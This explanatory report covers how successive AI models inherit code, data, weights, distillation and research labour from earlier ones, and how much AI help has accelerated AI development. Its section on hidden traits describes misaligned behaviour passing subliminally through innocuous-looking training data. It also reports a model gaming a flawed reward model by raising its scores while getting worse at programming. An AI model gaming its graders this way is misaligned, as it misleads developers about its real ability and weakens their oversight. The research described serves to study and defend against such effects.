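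For some inputs, 50% is never the labs' best choice, whatever a head start is worth. This happens if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because rushing through then spares the labs so much exposure to danger that slowing down slightly isn't worthwhile. It also happens if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having capable systems around rather than from building new ones. If safety research achieved nothing, the labs would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

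The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 5–10%. Gan thinks the figure for his model should be higher, because the survey estimates also cover futures in which AI never advances so fast. If 5–10% is about right for a fast takeoff, the labs in his model would put more than half of their compute into research even if they gained nothing from getting ahead of a rival.

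## What each model generation passes to the next

The claim that each AI model builds the next might mean that engineers reuse some old code, or that the old model does the work of a research laboratory. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, meant the second in June 2026 when he argued that before long "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). For now, people still run the process, and they take five kinds of resources from one generation to the next: research knowledge and code, data, weights, money and usage, and labour.

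### Research knowledge and code

A developer usually keeps most of the designs that worked last time and changes a few, because a mistake in a full-size training run can waste months of chip time. DeepSeek built its V3 model around two designs it had already tested in V2, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). One reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text. The other, called mixture of experts, divides much of the network into small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word, so 37 billion of V3's 671 billion weights are active at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the next main model kept the mixture of experts almost unchanged but got a new system for handling long texts.

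Developers also keep scaling fits, which are curves that predict how well a large model will do from the results of small ones. A common form is

*L*(*C*) = *c* + *aC*^(−*b*),

where *L* is the model's average penalty for predicting text, *C* is training compute and *c* is a floor that no amount of compute removes. Researchers estimate *a*, *b* and *c* from small runs. If *b* is 0.05, using 10,000 times as much compute shrinks the part of the penalty above the floor by 37%. OpenAI used a curve like this to predict GPT-4's final penalty from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A good fit helps the next team decide how large a model to train, and warns them early if the run is going badly.

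Some of the knowledge passed on is a list of fixes. While DeepSeek was training V4, the loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, sometimes jumped, and could jump again after engineers returned to an earlier saved copy. They solved this by capping extreme values inside the network and, after a jump, temporarily using slightly older weights to choose which sub-networks to use. They say they don't fully understand why these fixes work, but the next team can still use them.

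### Data

DeepSeek built V4's pretraining data on V3's, adding more long documents and more languages. The dataset grew from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to more than 32 trillion. Developers can also reuse tasks for reward training, as long as they aren't too easy for the new model.

Older models now write and grade some of the training material for newer ones. To train its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 programming problems whose official tests weren't public. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the older model V2.5 wrote programs that generated possible tests. DeepSeek threw out any test that gave the wrong result on a correct solution, then chose tests that caught incorrect solutions. This way, a weaker model can help train a stronger one without being able to solve the problems itself.

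DeepSeek used V3 to compare pairs of answers to everyday questions, four times per pair. It then used 66,000 pairs with a clear winner to train a reward model, which scores answers during later training. In V4, the model being trained also grades answers that no simple program can check, and its grading improves along with its answers.

### Weights and distillation

The most direct way to build on an earlier model is to keep training the same network. In August 2025, DeepSeek made V3.1 by training V3's base model on about 840 billion more tokens, less than 6% of the original amount. This is much cheaper than starting again, but the developer has to keep the old network's size and most of its design.

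Distillation transfers abilities from one network, the teacher, to another, the student, without copying weights. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them, with the same −log *p* penalty as in pretraining. A developer that owns the teacher can also see the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, and can train the student to match all of these probabilities instead of only predicting the token the teacher chose. This gives the student far more information at each step, because V4's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens.

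DeepSeek used this richer kind for V4. At each point in a text, the student's loss is

*D* = Σ *p*(student) × log[*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)],

added up over all possible next tokens. Suppose there are only three, to which the teacher gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.23. It falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and is especially large when the student favours a token the teacher considers almost impossible.

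DeepSeek compares the student model with its teacher on texts the student writes, so the student gets feedback on situations its own mistakes lead to. It might never encounter these if it trained only on the teacher's texts. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and programming, then distilled them all into one student using a weighted sum of their losses. These teachers belonged to the same generation as the student, so distillation needn't pass anything from an old model to a new one.

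### Money, usage and labour

Revenue from a successful model helps pay for the chips and staff needed to build its successor. The developer also learns what people want and where the model fails. For example, some of the questions DeepSeek used to train its reward model came from users who had agreed to share their data. A rival that copied the model's weights would not get its revenue or users.

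Labour means the old model does work that engineers or researchers would otherwise do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude now writes most of the company's code, up from a share in the low single digits before February 2025. Claude also runs experiments. In one project, Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the performance gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers after about a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

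### What starts again from nothing

A new pretraining run usually starts from random weights, as V3's did, so the new model may contain none of the old one's weights. One reason for starting over is that old weights rarely fit a new design. V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion weights, more than twice as many as V3, and connects them differently. Engineers can expand a smaller network into a larger one, but this saves less training when the new run will be much longer.

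Much of the improvement between generations also comes from more compute, and the old model contributes to this mostly by earning money to pay for it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that growth in compute had contributed more to the improvement than better methods had.

By a common estimate of six operations per active weight per token, training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, V4-Pro 9.7 × 10²⁴ and the smaller V4-Flash 2.5 × 10²⁴. Before post-training, V4-Flash beat V3.2, an updated V3, on 17 of the 24 tests DeepSeek ran. V4-Flash used less compute, so better designs and data must explain those wins.

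V4-Pro has largely the same design and training as V4-Flash, but nearly four times the compute and more than five times as many weights. On a test of factual recall, V3.2 scored 28, V4-Flash 30 and V4-Pro 55, so almost all of the gain came from size and compute. On a programming test, the scores were 63, 70 and 77, which suggests that methods and scale mattered about equally. Two tests from one company can't settle how much methods and scale each contribute in general, but they show that the balance depends heavily on the ability being tested.

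### DeepSeek's family tree

DeepSeek has published unusually full accounts of how its models descend from each other.

| Model | Starting weights | Main training |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Random | 14.8 trillion tokens of text |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Rewards for correct answers |
| R1 | V3-Base | Thousands of edited R1-Zero solutions, then about 800,000 examples, with rewards after each |
| Six distilled models | Qwen and Llama models | The same 800,000 examples |
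| V4-Pro | New pretraining run | 33 trillion tokens, then distillation from more than ten specialists |

R1-Zero was an experiment in learning to reason without human examples. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and a program checked whether each was correct. Training then made each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

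R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek collected some of its correct solutions, had people rewrite a few more naturally, and had a language model rewrite others in the same style. Staff checked the results, trained V3-Base on several thousand of them, and then gave it more reward training. They had this intermediate model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable solutions. They added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, some from V3's post-training data.

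DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and trained it on all 800,000 examples. After a last round of reward training, the model became R1, which scored 79.8% on AIME. R1 therefore inherited some of R1-Zero's reasoning as text, but none of the weight changes from R1-Zero's training. The examples came to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% of the amount in V3's pretraining. R1-Zero, the examples and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), about 5% of the 2.79 million that V3 took. V3's figure excludes the earlier research and trial runs.

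DeepSeek used the same examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME after this distillation. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47% after large-scale reward training instead. At least for small models, learning from a stronger model's examples worked much better than learning to reason through reward training.

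Models can also contribute to each other's training. DeepSeek built the R1 series from V3-Base, and it distilled a model from that series to give the finished chat version of V3 some of its reasoning ability. V4 kept V3's approach to data and much of its design, but DeepSeek ran pretraining again.

### Models that help to build themselves

In DeepSeek's account of R1, older models mainly supply text, tests and grades. OpenAI made a bolder claim in February 2026, when *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* called the new coding model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself".

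A model can't help build itself before its training has begun, so the claim is about early versions. OpenAI's researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, and to build tools that showed how the new model's behaviour differed from earlier models'. Engineers used it to find faults in the software that connects the model to files and other programs. One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done per user instruction. The model wrote simple rules for recognising progress, complaints and requests for clarification, applied them to all the session logs and produced a report.

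Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) rejected the headline "Codex built itself" as an overstatement, because other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. That seems right, since none of OpenAI's examples involves deciding what kind of model to build or inventing a new way to train it. Still, debugging is a large part of making a model, and a training fault can leave thousands of expensive chips doing useless work.

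By September, Anthropic was describing a larger role for Claude. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Another company might count tasks differently, and this share doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive.

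### How gains cross between developers

A developer's model may build on another developer's work, most easily through published research. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm that Keller Jordan and collaborators released in 2024 and that DeepSeek's rival Moonshot adapted for large models. Moonshot had itself borrowed much of the design of DeepSeek's V3 for Kimi K2.

Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI. Someone who leaves can't legally take the code or weights, but will remember which ideas failed, and papers seldom report that. The author list of *DeepSeek-R1* marks at least five people who had already left the team.

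Open weights let a rival skip pretraining, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models. They also expose every probability the model produces, so the rival can train its own model to match those probabilities, which carry more information than the output text alone.

With a closed model, rivals usually see only the finished text, which can still be useful and which they may even get by accident. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to train V3-Base, although it says it didn't deliberately add any. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) describes a deliberate method that needs no access to the teacher model's hidden reasoning. The teacher model is prompted for a brief solution, then prompted to expand on it.

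In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some DeepSeek prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers against a list of criteria. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

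800,000 examples were enough to teach small models much of R1's reasoning. MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times that figure, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of that figure. But the numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and grades and solutions are different kinds of training material.

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. It didn't publish those records or measure how much the rival models improved. It also used the episode to argue for chip export restrictions, which it already supported. So the account is good evidence that Anthropic saw large, coordinated use of Claude, but weaker evidence for its claim that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

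Distillation helps a follower more than a leader, because the leader has no better model to copy. It could slow the leader a little if investors expect rivals to copy each advance before it has paid for itself.

### Hidden traits and bad grades

A student model can also inherit traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In a more worrying version, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers. Its student gave them almost 10% of the time, even though it was trained only on numbers and the researchers had removed those with sinister associations, such as 666.

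The effect seems to depend on shared starting weights. The trait mostly failed to transfer between different base models. Changing a network to make it favour owls also slightly changes the numbers it produces. If a student starts from the same weights, learning to produce those numbers pushes its weights in a similar direction, so it comes to favour owls too. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version of this for one small training step.

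If this explanation is right, a rival that distils Claude into its own network is unlikely to pick up hidden traits this way, though it could still copy visible ones. The risk is greater inside a company, when specialist models and their student share a base model. Filtering the training text for bad content may not be enough there, because no single example looks bad.

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found that most of the transfer came from a few tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have produced different outputs. Leaving these tokens out of training largely removed the effect, and even rewording the prompts often suppressed it. But a developer can leave the tokens out only if it has some idea which trait to look for.

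A model used as a grader can also pass its faults to the model it helps train. When DeepSeek trained a model for too long on scores from its helpfulness reward model, the scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming, because it had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reward training.

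### Model collapse

If each model trains on text generated by the previous one, errors may build up over many generations. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model completed a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

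When a model learns only from an earlier model's output, rare things are the first to be lost. Suppose one word in every thousand is a particular word, and a model writes 1,000 words at random at that rate. There is a 37% chance that the word never appears. If it doesn't, the next model, trained only on that sample, has no way to learn it.

The usual reply is that developers keep their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. In their simple mathematical model, replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large as after the first. With accumulation, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, so it is about 1.55 times as large after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. However, Dohmatob, Feng and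 colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* that even a small fraction of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

How developers select training data also affects the risk of model collapse. DeepSeek trained R1 on solutions from the earlier model that had passed a check, rather than on everything it wrote, and each check adds information the model didn't supply. Unchecked text from the web is riskier, so DeepSeek removed mass-produced pages from V4's training data. Collapse seems to be a reason to keep good records and reliable checks rather than a limit on how many generations can follow one another.

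### Which inheritance could speed things up

AI developers mostly build on earlier models the way other engineers build on earlier products. Aircraft makers, for example, also reuse tested designs, old tools and the profits from their last model. Reuse makes each generation better than the last, but it doesn't necessarily keep shortening the time between generations. Suppose a new AI model would take 12 months to build from scratch, and inherited code and data save four months. Every generation then takes eight months. For progress to accelerate, the saving has to grow from one generation to the next.

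Money could keep each generation improving on the last for a while, since better models earn more and the revenue buys more chips, though factories and power stations take years to build. Distillation alone probably couldn't, because the student mostly learns what its teachers can already do. Combining distillation with reward training is more promising. R1-Zero found solutions that V3-Base seldom produced, and those solutions gave R1 a better start. A model with a better start can solve harder problems, and its solutions give its successor better examples to learn from.

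That cycle depends on reliable ways to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's reward training because it couldn't easily tell whether they were right. By V4, it was testing its models on formal proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check a business plan or a choice of research topic.

Labour could accelerate progress the most, because a model that is good at research could improve everything else passed to the next generation, including designs, data and checks. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work that Claude does well. If so, progress could accelerate even while people still choose the direction. But if the main limit is the number of chips available for experiments, adding AI researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for chips.

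## Has AI's help in building AI sped up progress?

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, but a company can get more work done without making faster progress, because it may write code it doesn't need or run experiments that fail. Lines of code are easy to count but are weak evidence of faster progress. Faster improvement in the models is much better evidence, though it could have other causes, such as more chips or more staff.

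### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures quantity rather than quality.

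Kwa (2026) estimated what that much code would mean for research. Thomas Kwa works at the evaluation group METR, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He considers a researcher who used to spend half their time coding and half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Economists often combine two inputs with a Cobb–Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. If AI multiplies code output by *M* and doesn't help with anything else, the researcher's total output grows by a factor of

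*U* = √*M*,

which is 2.83 if *M* is 8. Kwa calls *U* the researcher uplift.

Kwa found that the answer hardly changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this function assumes. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to the other work, so coding must have become extremely fast to yield eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough.

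| How well code substitutes for other work | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| As in Cobb–Douglas (elasticity 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well (elasticity 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code couldn't substitute for any other research work, researchers would need at most twice as much of it, not eight times as much, because even instant coding would only double the time they could spend on other work. So either researchers can replace some thinking with code, for instance by trying ten ideas instead of working out which is best, or they don't need much of the extra code. A reader of Kwa's analysis described something in between, where people could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

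Kwa lowers the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. AI also tends to write more lines for the same task. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers allowed to use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code is padded by a factor of 1.8, near the middle of that range, the uplift is only about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, but he thinks the true figure could be higher because AI must help with some work other than coding.

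Research speeds up by a smaller factor than research labour increases, because experiments also need chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same compute, a labour uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the speed would take an uplift of 3.5.

OpenAI's researchers also write code faster and run more experiments than they did at the start of 2026, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September. But OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than coding and experimentation have, because research has many other bottlenecks.

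### How much of the work AI does

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. This share is more informative than lines of code because it covers whole research tasks. In February, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's code, but people were still breaking the work into smaller steps.

The share of work Claude leads can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If the tasks Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would take 74% of the original time, which is about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with tasks that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and some of Claude's tasks may not have been done otherwise.

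OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second post from November, estimates how often its agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the software that runs finished models for users. If writing that software is what delays a release, the agents' success at monitoring won't bring the release forward much.

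### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey said AI let them produce four times as much. In October, staff who voted with emoji in informal polls estimated the speed-up from the company's best internal model at about 12 times. These estimates include help with reading and planning, which counts of code leave out, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of those developers were new to the tools, so today's staff may judge better.

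In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence for this because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

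The March survey is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in April that AI's contribution was still well short of doubling its progress. By Greenblatt's rule, four times as much labour would make research slightly more than twice as fast. The AI safety group Redwood Research complained in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that the survey was "mostly capturing vibes" and didn't correspond to any clear definition of productivity.

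### Time horizons

Tests of the models themselves avoid the problem of relying on staff impressions. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR has people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has each model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

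*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. The model itself may finish in minutes, because the horizon measures difficulty and not how long the model works.

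Understanding AI lists time horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks and estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

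Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, which is rapid but not clearly a new speed-up. *METR Time Horizons*, an article about METR's previous update, had already found tenfold annual growth, compared with about threefold before 2024. The clearest speed-up came in 2024, when Claude was still writing very little of Anthropic's code, so AI's help can't explain most of it. The article attributes it to rapid growth in reward training, which developers could expand quickly while it used only a small part of their compute. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reward training used a large part of that compute. Help from AI may be one reason growth hasn't slowed, but reward training may also have had more room to expand than the article assumed.

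The doubling time is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Comparing horizons from different task sets is also risky. METR changed its tasks between February, when the horizon was 12 hours, and November, when it was 27 hours. That increase is only slightly more than one doubling in nine months, much slower than METR's trend, but the change in tasks may explain the difference.

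Models do much worse when success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reward training helps less with such work because the results are hard to check. A longer time horizon on coding tasks is therefore good evidence that AI can carry out more of the research, but weaker evidence that it can decide what research to do.

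### Epoch's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests. Few models have taken all of them, so Epoch estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. A model of ability *C* taking a test of difficulty *D* should score about

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model that does well on hard tests can therefore get a high index without taking easy ones.

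Epoch sets the scale so that GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The original GPT-4 scored 126, and the 24-point gain from it to GPT-5 took 29 months. The leading models gained another 24 points in the next 15 months, reaching 174 in November 2026.

Part of this change also dates from before AI gave researchers much help. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees signs of a speed-up in 2024 in both Epoch's and METR's charts. A better test for a more recent change is to compare the past year with the already faster period from 2024 to 2025, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

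### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studying Anthropic's research from the inside. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models, but didn't try those models themselves. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the work. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

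Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. To include unreleased models, METR dated each model by when most Anthropic staff could use it. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those versions of the analysis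 fitted the data about equally well.

METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI now let them try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make very important contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although staff had seen early signs of it doing so.

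Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving and details of what might slow its research down. The company said it wanted to withhold information that would help other developers go faster. During the study, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

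There are still some reasons to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's staff hadn't expected a large speed-up, so they weren't simply confirming what they already believed. METR also published its complaints about the redactions, even though it recognised that it might lose access in future as a result.

Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In its public August risk report, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),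 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, it may have sped up the company's researchers much more. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speedup at about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

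Cotra starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by all the compute multipliers researchers have found. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add. If compute multipliers used to grow at a rate *g* and training compute at a rate *c*, effective compute grew at *g* + *c*. If it now grows twice as fast but training compute still grows at *c*, compute multipliers must grow at 2(*g* + *c*) − *c* = 2*g* + *c*. This is 2 + *c*/*g* times their old rate, which is three times if the two used to contribute equally and 2.5 times if compute multipliers used to contribute twice as much as training compute. Cotra uses a range of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up. If compute contributed more than better methods, as Ho and colleagues found for the period until 2023, the figure would be above three.

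Researchers find compute multipliers by running experiments, which take both labour and compute. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so the speed of discovery is √(labour × experiment compute). If experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, labour must have sped up four to nine times to make discovery two to three times faster.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When progress is faster, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, and each new compute multiplier takes more work. A constant amount of extra labour would speed up progress at first, but the effect would gradually fade. The speed-up in labour has to keep growing to sustain the faster pace for months, so she raises her estimate to about ten. If the starting figure was around six, the same rate of discovery now takes about 60% more labour than at the start.

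A tenfold speed-up would give researchers the equivalent of ten days for every calendar day. This is worth more than ten times as many researchers, because ten people can't think through one problem ten times as fast as one person. Cotra notes that ten is close to the staff polls' figure of 12, but METR considers the polls very loose evidence, so the match adds little evidence.

Small differences in the measured speed-up change the answer a lot. The table follows Cotra's reasoning except for the last step, about ideas getting harder to find. It assumes that compute multipliers and training compute used to contribute equally and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

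| Overall progress, compared with the old rate | Growth of compute multipliers | Speed of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

None of these rates would surprise METR, yet the highest labour figure is nearly ten times the lowest. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, as METR guesses, the labour figure is about 6.8 instead of 9.

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 fits the top row, which implies that AI had made overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. He was estimating the effect of coding help alone, between April and June, and Anthropic has started using stronger models since then. Still, the gap between 2.5 and ten is large. If Kwa is roughly right about the spring, then either AI's help grew very quickly over the summer, or it went well beyond coding, or something other than AI caused more of the speed-up than METR thinks.

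### Could something else explain the speed-up?

METR's finding on training compute counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic just built bigger models, but it doesn't cover compute for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, and some of that money could have bought more chips for research. If experiment compute were double its old trend, discovering compute multipliers 2.5 times as fast would take about three times the labour instead of six. Hiring could have a similar effect. The redacted evidence may address both possibilities, but the public evidence can't rule them out.

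One unusual model could also look like a lasting speed-up. Anthropic estimates that its index rose about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out later and was only one point above the trend, but it was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its score doesn't show that progress at the frontier had slowed again. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could be explained by a single jump, but that the newer internal models make that explanation untenable. Adding the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

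The choice of tests is a more serious concern. Anthropic's models now get nearly full marks on many of the tests in the company's index, which makes further gains difficult to measure. The index also covers tasks with clear goals, where reward training works best. It could therefore show progress at twice the old rate even if the models' research judgement improved much more slowly.

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper, and a company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already found. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies may tune their models more to the tests. The 1.4 figure is probably the better measure of whether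 AI as a whole is advancing faster, although it may understate how much AI helps the companies that use it most.

OpenAI's data also show a recent change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This supports the idea that something changed at more than one company, but OpenAI may simply have started training much larger models. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out more than two years earlier, so there was room for a much larger increase. If OpenAI published the training compute for each model, outsiders could work out how much of the fall came from larger training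 runs and how much from better methods.

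## Will the speed-up compound, and will the leader keep it?

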